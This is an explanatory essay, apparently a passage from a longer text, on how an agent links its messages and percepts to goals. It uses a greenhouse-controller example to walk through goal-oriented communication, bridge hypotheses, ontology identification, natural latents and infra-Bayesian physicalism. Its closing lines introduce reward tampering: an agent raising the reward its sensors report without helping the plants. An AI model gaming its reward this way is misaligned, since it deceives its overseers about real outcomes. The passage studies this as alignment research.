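The limiter changed what a command did, but the program and the gateway still used the same commands. Suppose the gateway breaks and the gardener fits one from another manufacturer, which switches the heater on when it receives the code 7F and ignores the word ON. The program has no manual for the new gateway and no shared language for requesting one. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) work out when an agent in this position can still achieve its goal.

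### Meaning as what a message achieves

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication leaves out meaning. Sudan explains in *Communication Amid Uncertainty* that this let engineers concentrate on delivering bits reliably, then the more pressing problem. A reliable link doesn't help the greenhouse program. Every bit of ON reaches the new gateway, but nothing happens.

Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, thinks it is far too hard in general for the program to work out what each of the gateway's codes means, and cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that different translations of a language can fit all the evidence equally well. Goldreich and colleagues instead identify the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves. They find the same idea in John Dewey and in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling "slab!" to an assistant. The call succeeds if the assistant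 brings a slab, whatever the assistant was thinking.

This approach needs a standard of success that stays fixed while the language varies. In an earlier version of the theory, Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, point out that the standard can't be a state of the agent, because a learning agent may change what its own states mean. They define goals mainly by the state of the environment. The later model has three parties:

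- The user is the agent that we are designing.
- The server is the intermediary. It comes from some class of possible servers, and the user doesn't know which one it has.
- The world is everything else. It includes a referee, who judges from the world's states whether the user is achieving its goal.

The referee is a mathematical device whose rulings the user may never learn. The parties exchange messages in rounds, and in each round the referee rules "success" or "failure", or postpones its ruling. The user achieves the goal if the referee rules "failure" only finitely many times and never postpones forever.

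In the greenhouse, a referee could judge by the air temperature and ignore the digit in HOT. This would supply the standard of right and wrong use that Müller found missing from Taddeo and Floridi's robot, but the standard would come from whoever chose the referee.

The standard is also loose. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, note that artificial agents trained together can solve a task almost perfectly with counterintuitive messages, and so do not accept good performance as sufficient evidence of meaningful communication. If two interpretations of the gateway's codes both keep the air warm, Goldreich and colleagues' theory gives no reason to prefer either. Juba accepts this and says linguists would call the subject pragmatics rather than semantics.

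### Two printers

Suppose the program also prints a daily report for the gardener. The printer is the server, and the referee checks the page that comes out. In Goldreich and colleagues' simplest version, the user receives one bit in each round and has to get the same bit printed. One possible printer prints the bit the user sends, and the other prints the opposite.

A user that knows which printer it has can easily use either one. But a user that doesn't know and receives no feedback sees the same thing with both, so the printers are observationally equivalent for it. Whatever bit it sends, one printer would print the right bit and the other the wrong one. Over an endless series of rounds, any fixed method therefore fails infinitely often with at least one of them.

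Now suppose the user also learns from the world whether the last bit was printed correctly. The user can then succeed with both printers by sending bits unchanged until it learns of a failure, and reversing them after that.

### Sensing, safety and viability

Goldreich and colleagues generalise this feedback to a sensing function, which the user computes from its own state. The function outputs 1 for "going well" or 0 for "going badly". The user's state can include anything it has seen or remembered, but the user cannot directly observe the referee's ruling.

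A sensing function is useful only if it has two properties. In their basic form, both must hold from every possible starting state, with probability 1:

- Safety: if the user is failing at its goal, the verdict is 0 infinitely often.
- Viability: the verdict is 0 only finitely often.

Viability and safety are properties of a sensing function paired with a particular user strategy and a particular server. Viability means that the sensing function eventually stops outputting zeros, and safety means that it would not stop if the user were failing. So if both hold for the same strategy and server, the user achieves its goal.

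Neither property is useful alone, since a function that always gives 0 is safe, because it never misses a failure, and one that always gives 1 is viable.

When a user doesn't know its server, safety has to hold with every server in the class, so that the user finds out when its current strategy doesn't suit the server it has. Viability only has to hold when the strategy suits the server.

The basic definitions don't limit how long a verdict may take, but stronger versions set a limit of B rounds. Strong viability requires the verdict to be 1 in every round after the first B. Strong safety requires a verdict of 0 within B rounds of a failure, unless the user still goes on to achieve its goal. These versions also allow the sensing function to violate these requirements with some small probability.

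### The universal strategy

With such a function, the user can try interpretations until one works. It needs a list of candidate strategies, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each with its own sensing function and its own B. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Adopt the first strategy on the list.
2. Ignore the verdicts for the first B rounds, in case the server needs time to recover from earlier messages.
3. After that, keep the strategy as long as the verdict is 1.
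4. At the first 0, move to the next strategy and go back to step 2.

If the user reaches a strategy whose sensing is viable with this server, it never switches to another, because no 0 arrives after the first B rounds. It can't keep a failing strategy forever, because safety guarantees a 0 eventually. It may settle on a strategy that nobody designed for this server, but only if that strategy works.

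If viability holds only with high probability, a good strategy may get a 0 by chance. The user then has to try it again later, so Goldreich and colleagues use a list of strategies that keeps returning to the start: 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

Their theorem says that a single user strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class, from any starting state, under these conditions:

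- The goal has the round-by-round form described above.
- A program can list the candidate strategies, and can work out the sensing function and the value of B for each.
- For every server in the class, the list contains a strategy whose sensing is strongly viable with that server and safe with all the servers in the class.

The list can be infinite. The basic theorem promises only that the failures will end. Strong safety also limits their number. If the sensing never breaks its rules, and the strategy that suits the server is number i on the list, the number of errors is at most

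2Bᵢ + 4(B₁ + B₂ + … + Bᵢ₋₁)

An error here is a failure, or a round that begins an excessively long wait for a ruling.

### Eight formats

Suppose the printer accepts one of eight formats and prints garbage from the other seven. A camera over the paper tray checks each page immediately and is never wrong. The program prints one report a day and changes format after each bad page.

The program makes no errors if the printer uses the first format on the list, and seven if it uses the eighth, one for each wrong format. The general formula gives a larger number for the eighth format, 2 + 4 × 7 = 30 with every B equal to 1, because it allows for slower verdicts than this camera's.

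A sensible program would put the most likely format first in its list. It would then print no bad pages if that guess is right, and a limited number if it is wrong. Goldreich and colleagues describe the universal strategy as a safeguard in case the user's beliefs about the server are wrong.

The table shows what happens when sensing is worse. The right format is eighth on the list, and the program returns to the top whenever it reaches the end.

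| Verdicts | Safe? | Viable with the right format? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | yes | yes | 7 bad pages, then none |
| Approves every page | no | yes | the first format for ever, and every page is garbage |
| Rejects every page | yes | no | 7 bad pages in every 8 |
| Rejects all garbage, and 1 good page in 10 | yes | no | about 7 bad pages in every 17 |

The case in the second row can easily happen by accident. Many devices acknowledge a job when they receive it, and a program that treats the acknowledgement as success will keep printing garbage.

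In the last row, the program uses the right format for ten days on average before the camera wrongly rejects a page. It then tries the seven wrong formats before returning to the right one. This is tolerable for a while, but the failures never end, so the program doesn't achieve its goal.

The program could repair the last camera by keeping statistics. The camera rejects a wrong format every day and the right one only one day in ten, so a verdict based on an ever longer run of recent days would eventually stop being wrong. The rule for reaching this verdict counts as a new sensing function, since the program computes it from what it has seen. The program can't repair a camera that approves everything this way, because the camera's verdicts are the same for garbage and good pages.

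### Why success must be possible from any state

By the time the program tries the eighth format, it has sent the printer seven days of nonsense. If one of the wrong formats had permanently corrupted the printer's memory, the right format would no longer work. The definitions of safety and viability therefore cover every starting state, which rules out traps like the frozen vent that made Kosoy's learner fail.

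This assumption is strong for a physical device. Goldreich and colleagues show that letting the user reset the server helps, because a reset stops earlier bad messages from affecting later exchanges. But resetting a gateway doesn't revive frozen plants. The error bound also counts every failure equally, so seven ruined pages count the same as seven frozen nights.

### When an agent can do without sensing

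For finite goals, in which the user must finish a task and stop, sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. Juba shows that one user strategy works with every server in a set if and only if some sensing function is safe for the set and viable with every server in it.

Suppose the program has to print a single report and then stop. By stopping, it indicates that the report is right. Its stopping rule is safe if it stops only when the report is right, and viable if it always stops eventually. Any program that can do the task meets both conditions, so it already contains a sensing function.

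The function might be very simple. If the gardener doesn't mind wasted paper, the program can print the report in all eight formats and stop. The verdict "all eight formats have been used" is then safe, and the program needs no camera. If the list of possible formats were infinite, the program couldn't use such a count to decide when to stop.

An endless series of reports doesn't have this problem. Goldreich and colleagues describe a forgiving goal, where a session succeeds if the right message arrives at some point, whatever else arrives with it. On day i, the program prints the report in the first i formats. If the printer uses format 50, the program fails for the first 49 days and succeeds every day after that. It achieves its goal without feedback, but it never learns that it has.

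Infinite goals like this one don't require sensing, though the gardener has to find the right page in a growing pile. It is also hard to think of a forgiving goal for the heater, since a night in which it goes through every possible setting isn't a success.

### Learning from each failure

When a candidate strategy fails, the universal strategy rules out only that one. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, show when a user can do better. They consider the case where each round of the goal is a separate task, sensing responds within one round, and each candidate strategy is a fixed rule that turns the latest incoming message into a reply.

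In the standard model of mistake-bounded online learning, a learner answers an endless series of questions and finds out after each answer whether it was right. A fixed but unknown rule from a known class determines the right answers. The learner's mistake bound is the largest number of wrong answers it can ever give.

Juba and Vempala prove that the two problems are essentially the same. The unknown rule corresponds to a strategy that suits the server, and the feedback corresponds to the sensing function's verdict. A learner with a mistake bound of m gives a user that makes at most m + 1 errors. Conversely, any user that makes at most m errors using only the sensing verdicts is a learner with a mistake bound of m.

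For example, suppose the greenhouse gets a new thermometer that reports a number from 0 to 7 on an unknown scale. The plants need heat when the reading is below some threshold, which could be any whole number from 1 to 8. This gives eight candidate rules, where rule k sends ON if the reading is below k and OFF otherwise. Rule 6 is correct, and the program gets accurate feedback each hour on whether it sent the right command.

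In a standard method called halving, the program chooses the answer that most of the remaining rules give. If that answer is wrong, the program discards every rule that gave it. The table shows an unlucky sequence in which the program breaks every tie the wrong way.

| Reading | Rules remaining | Votes for ON and OFF | Command | Verdict | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 4 and 4 | OFF | failure | 1 to 4 |
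| 5 | 5 to 8 | 3 and 1 | ON | success | none |
| 6 | 5 to 8 | 2 and 2 | ON | failure | 7 and 8 |
| 5 | 5 and 6 | 1 and 1 | OFF | failure | 5 |

Each mistake removes at least half the rules, so eight rules allow at most three mistakes. Trying the rules one at a time could lead to seven mistakes. Halving works here because there are only two possible commands, so if OFF is wrong, ON must be right. When a page comes out as garbage, by contrast, the program can rule out only one of the eight formats.

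In the second row, the program could have discarded rule 5, which voted for OFF. It keeps the rule because Juba and Vempala's proof uses a conservative learner, which changes nothing after a success. A positive verdict means only that the command was good enough, and in other tasks a different command might have been good enough too.

The extra error in m + 1 comes from their definition of safety. When the user fails, the sensing function must report the failure in that round unless no further error will follow. So the last failure can go unreported. The learner counts only reported failures, and there are at most m of them. With such sensing, the guarantee for the eight rules is at most four errors instead of three.

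The equivalence makes some large classes of strategies practical. One is linear threshold rules, which multiply each of n readings by a weight, add the results, and send 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The number of such rules grows exponentially with n and with the number of bits in each weight, but the number of mistakes grows only polynomially. This confirmed a conjecture by Goldreich and colleagues that simple strategies would allow much more efficient universal users.

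The equivalence also carries over lower bounds on errors. If every possible reply is right under some candidate rule, then in the worst case the user makes at least half as many errors as there are possible replies. Suppose the incoming message and the reply each have 10 bits, and each bit of the reply depends on whether some subset of the incoming bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the user learns only whether each reply was right or wrong, any user can be forced into at least 512 errors, half the number of possible replies.

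If each negative verdict also identifies one wrong bit in the reply, the user makes far fewer mistakes, needing at most 100 to learn the whole rule. This feedback splits the choice among 1,024 replies into yes-or-no questions. As with the heater, knowing that an answer is wrong is then enough to identify the right one.

### Passwords

For some classes of servers, no user strategy works well with every server in the class. One such class comes from adding a password to any server that can help the user, so that the server does nothing unless a message begins with the right string of ℓ bits. A user that knows the password does as well as before. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if a user doesn't know the password and can't succeed without the server, some password causes at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors on average.

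The argument is simplest when the referee rules "failure" in every round without the server's help. For a 20-bit password:

1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords. Suppose somebody picks one at random.
2. All wrong guesses get the same silence, so the user learns nothing from them except that they were wrong.
3. In the first 524,288 rounds, the user can try at most half the passwords. With probability at least 1/2 it misses the right one, and all these rounds are failures.
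4. The expected number of errors is therefore at least 524,288/2 = 262,144, or 2^(ℓ−2), and at least one password must do as badly as this average.

At one attempt a minute, that is about six months of failures. The general bound for 20 bits is only about 362 errors, because a referee that postpones its rulings records fewer of them.

This matters even for real devices without passwords. As Juba notes, many protocols begin with a fixed identifying string, and a device that doesn't receive it ignores the rest. So the universal strategy's long search is unavoidable for a large enough class of servers, and a user has to know something about the server in advance to succeed faster. One proposal Juba describes is to assume that the server's designer had a typical population of users in mind, and to draw strategies at random from a similar population.

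### Where the sensing comes from

Goldreich and colleagues advise against implementing their strategies. They present their theorems as feasibility results, showing that success is possible and leaving efficient methods to later work. The 2022 survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* credits their model with laying the foundation for modern goal-oriented communication, but says it can guide design only for simple systems such as a server and a printer.

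A more basic objection is that the theory assumes sensing. The user must already be able to tell whether things are going well, even though the user starts out unable to understand the server.

For some goals, the user can check for itself whether it has succeeded. Suppose the user is a program that needs the factors of a large number from a powerful computer whose language it doesn't know. It can try different interpretations of the computer's reply and multiply together the factors each one gives. If the product equals the original number, the factors are correct, even if the computer is designed to deceive the user. Juba and Sudan's first work on the subject extended this to much harder problems, where the user questions the computer so that false answers would almost certainly contradict each other or fail a check.

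The objection has more force when the user can't check the result by calculation. Juba considers a device that has to keep working after its network changes to a new packet format. The Internet Protocol, which carries the packets, never confirms that a packet arrived or that the receiver decoded it correctly, so the device has no sensing. Juba had to assume that a second protocol runs on top and sends acknowledgements, and that the new format differs from the old one in only a simple way, so that a short check value attached to each message would expose a wrong decoding.

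This example supports the objection, since the feedback came from the added assumptions, not the theory. But the theory did show what was missing, and Goldreich and colleagues recommend that designers use it to find such gaps. A printer that reports what it printed is more useful to an unfamiliar computer than one that reports only that a job arrived.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that if sensing is strongly safe with a wide enough class of helpful servers, it is also safe with every other server, including hostile ones. Suppose a hostile server could fool the program's sensing. The program sends only messages up to a certain length before it is fooled. We can then build a server that copies the hostile one for messages up to that length and behaves helpfully for longer ones. This server is helpful, because a user that pads its messages can succeed with it. But it fools the program exactly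 as the hostile one did, which contradicts the assumption that the sensing was safe with all helpful servers in the class.

This would be hard for the greenhouse program to satisfy. It must determine whether its commands are warming the air, but its only evidence is a digit from the gateway whose codes it is trying to learn. If its sensing function gives a 1 whenever the gateway reports warm air, a gateway stuck at 1 will make the program approve the first code it tries, and the plants will freeze. The program needs a verdict that depends on the air even when the gateway is faulty, so somebody must first establish that some physical sensor can be trusted.

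## How can an agent connect its readings to a model of a world that contains it?

A gardener who suspects a sensor first checks where it hangs and what it is wired to. The greenhouse program could do the same only if it had a model of the greenhouse that included the thermometer, the gateway and its own computer. Even a perfect physical model that listed the state of every atom in the greenhouse would not be enough. The list would include the voltage in the memory cell that stores HOT, along with millions of other voltages and the mercury in an old, unconnected thermometer. Nothing in the list would mark which of these is the program's percept, so when a 1 arrived, the program couldn't tell whether the model had predicted it.

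A bridge hypothesis supplies this link, by stating how the states of a physical model correspond to the agent's percepts. If a bridge b assigns a percept b(w) to each world state w, then

P(next percept is p) = total probability of the states w for which b(w) = p

Without b, the physical model assigns no probability to any percept, so no percept could count for or against the model. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) treats this as part of naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about the world while regarding its own computations as processes in that world.

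### Moving the thermometer

Suppose the gardener moves the thermometer from the plant bench to a hook under the roof. Glass, air and sunlight still obey the same laws, but a reading of 1 now means that the air under the roof, rather than at the bench, is above 25 °C.

A program that treats its bridge as a hypothesis can discover that the thermometer has moved. Suppose that on a sunny winter morning the gateway sends a 1 with probability 0.8 if the thermometer is under the roof and 0.1 if it is at the bench. The program starts 99% sure that the thermometer is at the bench. Each 1 on such a morning multiplies the odds that the thermometer is under the roof by 8. After five such mornings in a row, treated as independent, the odds are 8⁵/99, or about 331 to 1, in favour of the roof.

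A program with a fixed bridge gives the roof hypothesis a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise it. It has to explain the extra 1s through its model of physics, perhaps by concluding that the bench now holds heat better, so it leaves the heater off and the plants freeze. Bensinger objects to fixed bridges for this reason. The designers aren't certain how an agent's percepts arise from the physical world, and fixing the bridge doesn't remove that uncertainty.

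A bridge can also link percepts to the agent's own hardware, such as the memory cell that holds HOT. The revision needed then depends on the event.

| Event | Laws of physics | Bridge from percepts to the air | Bridge from percepts to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener moves the thermometer | same | changes | same |
| Engineer moves the program to another computer | same | same | changes |

If the program has only the bridge to hardware, it can treat the thermometer's position as another fact about the world, but it still has to identify which memory cell is its own.

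### Simple physics or a simple bridge

Percepts test the physics and the bridge together, so an agent can often simplify one by complicating the other. Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees only patches of cyan, magenta and yellow. Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that the other tiles are white, black or grey, and that each patch of colour comes from one of its four neighbours. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

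- On Hypothesis A, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The tiles change according to two rules, each with an exception.
- On Hypothesis B, the colours work the same way except that a grey tile to the north looks like a black one. The tiles need only one rule, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.

The hypotheses predict different future colours. Until Cai sees them, which hypothesis it prefers depends on how heavily its prior penalises complexity in the bridge compared with complexity in the physics.

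An agent that penalizes complicated bridges too little could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. An agent that penalizes them too much will conclude that the world consists of things shaped just like its percepts, so the greenhouse program would believe in a world of 1s and 0s with no air.

Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, argues that even a purely physical agent that completely understood its own workings would need a bridge hypothesis, because an agent needs one process that brings in new data and another that the data can revise. If nothing connects them, the agent collects data and then throws it away. The only possible alternative he knows of is updateless decision theory, which does away with updating altogether, and he says he doesn't understand it well enough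 to judge. MIRI also doubts whether an agent should keep separate accounts of itself, the physical world and the bridge between them, since babies don't seem to learn that way.

### Finding the agent in its own world

Actions raise a similar problem. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long calculation. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

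Whether the agent should try for all ten depends on how hot its hardware gets while it calculates. A model that connects the agent to the world only through commands and percepts can't represent that heat, because it isn't a command. The greenhouse program faces a mild version of the game when its computer warms the thermometer.

To score an agent in this game, we would have to find it within the environment and work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Soares thinks nobody knows how to do either in general. He lists three open questions about naturalized induction:

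- Which possible worlds contain a given agent? This requires a definition of what it is for a world to run an algorithm.
- How should we score the agent's learning, when the world can alter the agent and the agent can build new sensors?
- How much weight should each possible world get in advance?

An agent limited to hypotheses that it has time to compute still can't include the world that contains it among them. An agent that checks many simulations, each of which may run for up to t steps, itself takes more than t steps. Simulating a world that contains the agent would therefore exceed the limit, so the agent gives its own existence a probability of zero.

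### An agent told to make diamond

A bridge connects the agent's model to its percepts. If the agent's goal concerns something outside the agent, the goal must also connect to the model and stay connected when the model changes. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

The standard example is an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms, give it a fixed bridge between those hypotheses and its webcam data, and have it count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.

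The agent then sees the results of experiments in quantum physics. We want it to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to go on making diamond. But none of its hypotheses contains protons. The simplest one that fits the results is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to the webcam. The agent will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer. Its actions are hard to predict, but it would have no reason to make diamond in our world.

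Giving the agent today's physics avoids this particular failure, but physicists may still find something more fundamental than quantum fields. Bensinger (2014), in the discussion of *Bridge Collapse*, notes that a designer around 1900 might have thought it safe to assume that the world is made of atoms. He doubts that designers can fix this by making the agent open to every possible ontology, because they would still have to decide what counts as an ontology.

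An unrestricted agent has a different problem, because its hypotheses could be any programs that predict the webcam's output. One of them may contain an excellent model of the world, but nobody knows how to search an arbitrary program for the part that represents diamond. The same difficulty could arise without new physics, whenever the agent finds a more efficient way to store what it knows.

Arbital suggests restricting hypotheses to a form that people can search, such as networks of causes and effects. The designers could then describe diamond either by its structure, as things each bound to four similar things, or by its effects, as the usual cause of pictures of diamonds. Neither description would settle every case. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Whether a crystal made of it counts as diamond depends on what the designers wanted diamond for,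 and they may never have considered that question.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem arises only because the example has a goal written directly into the agent's model of physics, which the commenter thinks nobody should do. If the agent instead learns what "diamond" refers to from its percepts, the commenter argues, it can relearn this the same way under the new physics. The objection seems right about goals that programmers write by hand. But it relies on a learning method that picks out diamond itself and not, say, whatever produces the right pictures, and no one has yet specified such a method.

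### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a procedure for a simple class of models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces percepts with certain probabilities. The agent has a utility function U, which gives a value to every state of its old model, but it now prefers a new model.

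The procedure looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ from old states to new ones, and requires two things of the pair:

- Each model should be able to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts.
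- Translated states should lead to the same percepts as the originals.

Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of percept probabilities. D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is 0 when they match. The best φ and ψ are those that minimise

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

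In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The table shows the best map from ten runs. For comparison, it also includes a second goal, to stand in the second cell from the left.

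| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected. The result for the second goal is less clear, because the new middle cell gets half the value of the second cell. That is a reasonable compromise between the two models, but the agent's designer might have wanted only the second cell to have value.

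De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that both models use the same commands and percepts, so it would not apply if the gardener swapped the thermometer for one that reports eight levels instead of two. De Blanc leaves open how to handle a replaced sensor.

A more basic limitation is that the method compares only transitions and percepts. Suppose the old model just had "plants", while the new one distinguishes living plants from plastic ones that the program's sensors can't tell apart. If both kinds behave alike in the new model, nothing in the formula gives the living ones a higher value.

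### Goals that concern hidden variables

The corridor agent had an explicit utility function, but people don't. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that this makes it hard even to define what an AI should learn about their goals. People care mostly about things they have to infer, which are latent variables in their models of the world. For instance, the gardener wants healthy roots but sees only leaves. She wants the roots to actually be healthy, not just to believe that they are.

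The variable "healthy roots" belongs to the gardener's model, and her model may be wrong. Wentworth gives the extreme example of somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI can't make ghosts happy if there are none, and making the person believe the ghosts are happy isn't what the person wanted. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a given model, if anything does, and what "correspond" means.

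An AI that uses the person's model will share that model's mistakes, but its own model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

Watching how people behave doesn't solve the problem, because people act on their estimates. The gardener waters a plant whose leaves droop, whether or not its roots are healthy. We also can't learn anything from her choices about how much she values things she can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet. Asking her to rank photographs of possible greenhouses has a similar flaw, since she will rank a greenhouse with hidden root rot as high as one with none.

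Some latent variables seem to correspond to something in the world. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps predict others.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that another's model contains its concept. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both use probabilities to predict the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Their predictions agree, but their latent variables may be completely different. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

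- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. Λ therefore explains everything that the two have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two widely separated portions of it. We can work out the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about the details of one portion from the details of the other.

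The theorem is that if Λ is natural, then any latent variable of Bob's that also satisfies mediation determines Λ. Anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Since we can work out Λ from either observable, Λ is something they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it.

The converse also holds, so only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially explains everything it shares with X₂. He can also use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

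Both results are robust to small errors. Instead of exact redundancy, we can require that seeing either observable leaves at most some small number of bits of uncertainty about Λ.

Suppose a thermometer at each end of the greenhouse has its own cable to the program. The air is hot everywhere or cold everywhere, with equal probability, and each digit is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Let X₁ be a batch of digits from the first thermometer and X₂ a batch from the second, all taken while the air stays the same. "The air is hot" then satisfies mediation exactly, and how closely it satisfies redundancy depends on the batch size.

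| Digits in each batch | Chance that the majority is wrong | Uncertainty left about the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 11 | about 0.03% | less than 0.004 bits |

With eleven digits, "the air is hot" is very nearly a natural latent. If Bob thinks in terms of fast and slow molecules, and his variable explains why the two thermometers agree, that variable must nearly determine Alice's. Naturalness also helps with the distance problem, which is why a symbol should be about the air rather than a nearer cause. The exact sequence of digits from one thermometer isn't natural, because it can't be recovered from the other thermometer.

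This help depends on the thermometers having separate cables. If both send their digits through one gateway, and a fault sometimes makes the gateway reverse every digit, the air temperature no longer explains all the agreement between their readings. Each batch then reveals the temperature as the gateway transmits it, which is the natural latent.

Often no natural latent exists. Two variables have an exact one only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from each variable alone, and the variables are independent given that quantity. Single digits from the two thermometers have no exact natural latent, even though they agree 82% of the time. Every combination of 1s and 0s can occur, so no quantity that varies can be determined with certainty from each digit alone.

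The theorem therefore solves the pointers problem only for some concepts. The gardener and the AI must make the same predictions about the relevant observables and divide them up the same way, though they may disagree about other things. The state of one plant's roots may leave traces in only one place, and then it isn't redundant. Wentworth and Lorell have some reason to hope that many ordinary concepts qualify. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must already have had a short list of things the word might refer to.

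### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Natural latents help to translate between models, but they don't say which part of the world is the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory in late 2021 that tries to derive this from the agent's hypotheses. They call it infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Kosoy gives an overview in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). It works roughly as follows:

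1. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but an agent that hasn't run the program may be uncertain about it.
2. A calculation called the bridge transform finds which programs the universe runs. The idea is that the universe runs a program if its physical state depends on what that program outputs.
3. The agent's percepts follow from this. For the greenhouse program to receive a 1 is for the universe to run the program on the input 1.
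4. The agent's loss, the quantity that it tries to keep low, depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. It doesn't depend directly on percepts.

Under one hypothesis, a lamp is lit exactly when a program Q outputs 1 instead of 0. Changing Q's output to 0 while keeping the lamp lit would contradict this hypothesis, so the universe it describes runs Q. Under another hypothesis, the lamp follows a clock. We can then change Q's output without changing the lamp or contradicting the hypothesis, so the lamp gives us no reason to say that the universe runs Q.

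The same test identifies the greenhouse program's percept, so nobody has to tell the agent which memory cell is its own. When the gateway sends a 1, the heater's state depends on what the program outputs for 1, not on what it would have output for 0.

The test would fail with ordinary probabilities. If an agent is sure that Q outputs 1, then changing the output to 0 contradicts its beliefs whatever the lamp does, and the universe would seem to run every program. Giving Q's output a probability of one half doesn't help, because setting the output to 0 in every case contradicts that too. The "infra-Bayesian" solution is to use a set of probability distributions and choose the action with the best worst case. This lets the agent leave Q's output and its own future choices completely open.

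The worst-case rule causes the theory's best-known difficulty, the monotonicity problem. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. If the lamp follows a clock, Q may or may not be running somewhere. Suppose the agent wants Q not to run, perhaps because it would create a mind in pain. In the worst case Q runs whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The theory therefore works only for agents that never count an additional running program as a loss.

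One reply is to accept the restriction and describe bad outcomes as missing good ones. Frost is then bad for the gardener because it stops the universe from running the processes that make up a healthy plant. This works for plants, but it implies that a life of agony is never worse than no life at all, which most people would reject. Another reply is to change the theory so that it can also establish that a program isn't running. That would remove the restriction, but it requires a stricter account of what it means to run a program, which reopens part of the problem the bridge transform was meant to solve.

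### What each approach needs in advance

These approaches answer different parts of the question, and each starts from something that a designer has to supply.

| Approach | What the designer must supply | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | a range of possible physical worlds and bridges, and a penalty for complexity in each | beliefs about which physical states its percepts reflect |
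| De Blanc's maps | two finite models with the same commands and percepts, and a utility function for the old one | a utility function for the new one |
| Natural latents | observables that both agents predict alike and divide up in the same way | a guarantee that some concepts translate |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | joint hypotheses about physics and programs, the agent's own code, and a loss that depends on which programs run | its percepts and its place in the world, without a separate bridge |

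The greenhouse program would probably benefit most from a revisable bridge and a second thermometer on its own cable. The bridge would let the program detect that somebody had moved a sensor, and the second thermometer would give it a variable that depends more on the air than on either device. Neither would convey that the gardener cares about her plants. Somebody still has to put that into a form the program can use, most easily a number that arrives through the interface along with the digits.

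## What happens when an agent is rewarded for what its sensors report?

The simplest way to give the greenhouse program a goal is to send it a reward that is high when the plants do well and low when they don't. But the reward arrives through the interface, so the program receives only a report about the plants. An agent that can affect the report can raise its reward without helping the plants.

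### Strawberries and pictures of strawberries

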